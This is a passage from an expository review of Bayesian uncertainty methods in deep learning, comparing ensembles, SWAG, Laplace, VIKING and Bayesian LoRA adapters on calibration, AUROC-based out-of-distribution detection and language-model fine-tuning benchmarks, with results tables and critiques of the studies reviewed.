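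They measured calibration with a signed version of ECE that drops the absolute values, so it equals accuracy minus mean confidence over the whole test set. A negative value means overconfidence. Most models were either overconfident or underconfident on nearly all their predictions, so positive and negative errors cancelled out very little.

On the three image tasks, every ensemble was more accurate and better calibrated than every single model, even though all the members started from the same pretrained weights and initially differed only in their last layers. Replacing the ordinary members with SWAG or dropout models helped only slightly more. Last-layer Laplace was well calibrated on the animal photographs but clearly less accurate than the other methods on the satellite and cell images, which is unexpected because it rarely changes the predicted class. The cell task has 1,139 classes,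 which gives many more chances for two close logits with different variances to swap order. Drawing more samples hardly helped.

The pattern did not hold on text. Seligmann and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model, to recognise toxic comments and to predict the star ratings of product reviews. Ensembles were no more accurate than single models and almost never better calibrated. Bayes by Backprop, applied to the last layer, and a related variational method were the most accurate, but Bayes by Backprop was no better calibrated than MAP and was more overconfident on the reviews. SWAG was the least confident on both tasks.

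They suspect that the ensemble members started so close together that they ended up in the same region of weight space. A shared start can't be the whole explanation, because the image ensembles had one too and still gained. Training length was also similar, at 84,000 updates for the toxic comments and 97,000 for the animal photographs. Both text tasks used DistilBERT, so that architecture could be the cause.

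### How AUROC measures detection

To detect unfamiliar images, a method gives each image a score that should be higher when the image is unfamiliar. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of unfamiliar images caught against the share of familiar images flagged by mistake, as the threshold for raising a flag moves. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one:

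$$\text{AUROC} = P(s_{\text{unfamiliar}} > s_{\text{familiar}}) + \tfrac12 P(s_{\text{unfamiliar}} = s_{\text{familiar}})$$

Suppose four familiar images score 0.05, 0.10, 0.30 and 0.40, and three unfamiliar ones score 0.20, 0.35 and 0.60. Pairing each unfamiliar image with each familiar one gives 12 pairs. The unfamiliar images score higher than two, three and four of the familiar ones, respectively, so the AUROC is $9/12 = 0.75$, compared with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

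AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a badly calibrated network can have a perfect AUROC. It also isn't affected by how rare unfamiliar images are. If one image in 100 is unfamiliar, a threshold that catches 90% of the unfamiliar images and wrongly flags 10% of the familiar ones will be correct in only one flag out of 12.

### Detection on the four datasets

Both 2025 studies of the four datasets report AUROC. Each heading in this table lists the training dataset first and the source of the unfamiliar images second. CIFAR-100 shares no classes with CIFAR-10, but its images look similar.

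| Method | MNIST, Fashion-MNIST | Fashion-MNIST, MNIST | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Earlier study* | | | |
| MAP | 0.924 | 0.714 | 0.816 |
| Projected posterior | 0.926 | 0.861 | **0.836** |
| Loss-projected posterior | 0.899 | **0.914** | 0.800 |
| SWAG | 0.917 | 0.685 | 0.782 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 0.793 | 0.768 | 0.801 |
| *VIKING study* | | | |
| MAP | 0.928 | 0.728 | 0.778 |
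| VIKING | **0.972** | 0.898 | 0.805 |
| IVON | 0.948 | 0.801 | 0.714 |

A good NLL on ordinary images does not reliably predict these scores. On Fashion-MNIST, the loss-projected posterior has an NLL of 1.529, nearly five times MAP's in the same study, but it detects digits best. SWAG has almost the same NLL as MAP but detects digits slightly less well. On SVHN, SWAG's accuracy is within 0.2 points of MAP's, but its AUROC against CIFAR-10 images is 0.777, compared with MAP's 0.960.

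The choice of score may explain part of this. *Bayes without Underfitting* scores the MAP network by its highest softmax probability and the other methods by the largest variance of any logit across the sampled networks. Fadel and colleagues use the variance of the softmax probabilities for VIKING and IVON. A method could do badly because its samples are uninformative or because variance is the wrong score to compute from them. Scoring SWAG by its highest averaged probability would help show which.

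VIKING beats its own MAP network in all three columns, but on CIFAR-10 the comparison again depends on the starting network. Fadel and colleagues print VIKING's 0.805 ± 0.003 in bold as the best result, although their table omits the earlier study's MAP network, at 0.816, and its projected posterior, at 0.836 ± 0.004. Given the ± values, the gap between VIKING and the projected posterior is unlikely to be chance.

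Two columns of the VIKING table may be swapped. For networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, Fadel and colleagues report that their MAP network has an AUROC of 0.791 against KMNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters, and 0.659 against EMNIST, which extends MNIST with letters. The earlier study reports nearly the reverse, with 0.664 against KMNIST and 0.788 against EMNIST. Different training could explain this, but such a close match in reverse would be quite a coincidence. If the columns are swapped for the newly trained methods, VIKING's AUROC against KMNIST is 0.830 rather than 0.926, which puts it below the loss-projected posterior's 0.907 instead of above it.

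Neither table includes a deep ensemble. *Bayes without Underfitting* has one in a harder test, with a network of 4 million weights trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. The training set left out certain kinds of face, which the network then had to recognise as unfamiliar:

| Method | Photographs of food | Bald | Eyeglasses | Mustache |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network, highest logit | 0.959 | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.40 |
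| Deep ensemble | 0.957 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| Projected posterior | 0.958 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| SWAG | 0.740 | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.49 |

A single network detects photographs of food as well as any other method. On bald faces it does worse than chance, which means its predictions were usually more confident on those than on familiar faces. The ensemble makes up most of the difference, and the projected posterior does better still. Easy detection tests can therefore hide large differences between methods, much as MNIST hides differences in accuracy.

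### The price of better detection

Jordahn and colleagues tested the CIFAR-10 ensembles described earlier on SVHN and CIFAR-100 images. With few members, adding a Gaussian around each one improved both detection AUROC and NLL on ordinary images. With 10 or 20 members, it still raised AUROC slightly but worsened NLL. The best Gaussian method for detection varied with the dataset and the network.

This is probably because the Gaussian adds disagreement on every image. The added disagreement is useful on unfamiliar images but makes a large ensemble underconfident on ordinary ones. Jordahn and colleagues think the gain in detection is too small to justify the extra tuning.

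The trade-off was similar when *Bayes without Underfitting* applied the loss-projected posterior to a larger network, a pretrained vision transformer with 28 million weights. Few users would accept it, because AUROC for separating ImageNet photographs from pictures of places rose only from 0.751 to 0.756, while accuracy fell from 72.6% to 71.6% and NLL rose from 1.358 to 1.427.

### Adapting language models

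Sampling all the weights of a language model with billions of them is out of reach for most researchers, so recent work puts the uncertainty into a small add-on. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a pretrained weight matrix $W_0$ and learns a correction made of two thin matrices:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

If $W_0$ is a square matrix with 4,096 rows and the adapter has rank 8, $A$ and $B$ together have 65,536 entries, compared with 16.8 million in $W_0$. In 2026, Samplawski and colleagues benchmarked nine ways of training or sampling such adapters on Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights.

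Three of the methods are new here. BLoB is Bayes by Backprop applied to $A$. ScalaBL is also variational, but learns a distribution over only eight numbers per adapter. TFB adds as much noise to a trained adapter as it can without noticeably worsening the fit to the training data. The benchmark doesn't include SWAG, IVON or VIKING, so it can test only part of the ranking found on small images.

These are the results for the 8-billion-weight model on Winogrande, a common-sense test with two possible answers per question. The columns give accuracy, ECE and NLL after training on 640 or 10,234 questions.

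| Method | 640 questions | 10,234 questions |
|---|---|---|
| No weight decay | 76.0%, 0.227, 2.614 | **85.9%**, 0.053, 0.362 |
| MAP | 76.4%, 0.222, 2.351 | 85.8%, 0.054, 0.361 |
| Temperature scaling | 76.0%, 0.126, **0.583** | **85.9%**, 0.058, 0.369 |
| Ensemble of ten | 76.0%, 0.198, 1.803 | 85.2%, 0.052, 0.358 |
| Laplace | 76.0%, 0.189, 0.605 | **85.9%**, **0.023**, **0.338** |
| BLoB | **77.1%**, **0.108**, 0.613 | 85.0%, 0.035, 0.356 |
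| ScalaBL | 76.1%, 0.125, 0.648 | 82.5%, **0.023**, 0.390 |
| TFB | 76.1%, 0.199, 1.867 | 85.7%, 0.041, 0.361 |

The ranking from the small image datasets does not hold here. The ensemble has no lead in accuracy, and with 640 questions its NLL is about three times that of Laplace or BLoB. Assigning probability 1/2 to each answer would give an NLL of $\ln 2 = 0.693$. The ensemble and both kinds of ordinary fine-tuning do far worse than that, even though they answer three quarters of the questions correctly. With 10,234 questions, most of the differences in NLL disappear.

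Samplawski and colleagues conclude that Bayesian methods help most when training data are scarce, but the length of training may matter as much. Every run took 5,000 steps of four questions each, so the model saw each question about 31 times when trained on 640 questions and only about twice when trained on 10,234. Stopping earlier might have removed much of the overconfidence without any Bayesian method.

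Temperature scaling also had an advantage on Winogrande, where the validation set contained 30,164 labelled questions, 47 times as many as the smaller training set. Anyone who had those labels would train on them. The comparison is fairer on OpenBookQA, a set of school science questions with 4,957 for training and 500 for validation. There, the NLL was 0.221 for temperature scaling, 0.217 for BLoB, 0.210 for ScalaBL and 0.285 for the ensemble.

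As in the VIKING study, the ensemble's NLL is sometimes so high that its members must have been worse than the separately trained single adapters. On a task of matching a plotted curve to its equation, the single adapter had an accuracy of 96.6% and an NLL of 0.092 with the 8-billion-weight vision-language model, while the ensemble had 95.2% and 0.132. The ensemble was also worse with the two smaller models. Samplawski and colleagues trained the ten member adapters without weight decay and in parallel, and the parallel training may have left each of them less fully trained. Because the members were worse than the single adapters, the benchmark is weaker evidence against ensembles than it looks.

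### Shifted questions and a choice of what to label

Unlike in the study by Ovadia and colleagues, the order of the methods survived a shift in subject. Samplawski and colleagues trained adapters on OpenBookQA and tested them on exam questions from a different benchmark. These are the NLLs for the smallest model, where guessing among the four answers would score 1.386:

| Method | OpenBookQA | Biology | Physics |
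|---|---|---|---|
| BLoB | **0.741** | 1.136 | **1.376** |
| Temperature scaling | 0.782 | 1.146 | 1.407 |
| ScalaBL | 0.785 | **1.120** | 1.417 |
| TFB | 0.909 | 1.326 | 1.636 |
| Laplace | 0.925 | 1.346 | 1.689 |
| Ensemble of ten | 1.063 | 1.537 | 1.785 |
| No weight decay | 1.213 | 1.782 | 1.979 |
| MAP | 1.218 | 1.778 | 2.019 |

The methods rank in the same order on physics as on OpenBookQA, but their probabilities were less reliable on physics. BLoB's ECE tripled, from 0.052 to 0.161, and BLoB was the only method to beat guessing on physics, though only slightly. Ordinary fine-tuning left these adapters so overconfident that anything that lowered their confidence helped on both kinds of question, which may be why temperature scaling still worked here.

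It also held up when Samplawski and colleagues added heavy noise to medical scans and asked an 8-billion-parameter model yes-or-no questions about them. The ordinary adapters stayed confident in their wrong answers, while BLoB, ScalaBL, TFB and Laplace were much less confident in theirs. Temperature scaling was competitive with these four methods.

The order did change when the uncertainty estimates were used for *active learning*, in which a model starts with a few labelled examples and chooses which ones a person should label next. Samplawski and colleagues started with ten curve-matching questions and added ten at a time. The sampling methods picked the questions on which their sampled adapters disagreed most, and the single adapters picked those with the most evenly spread probabilities. ScalaBL did especially well, and the ensemble and TFB also did well. BLoB, which led on OpenBookQA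 and physics, did about as well as dropout. Laplace did worse than the other sampling methods, perhaps because so few examples give a poor estimate of the curvature.
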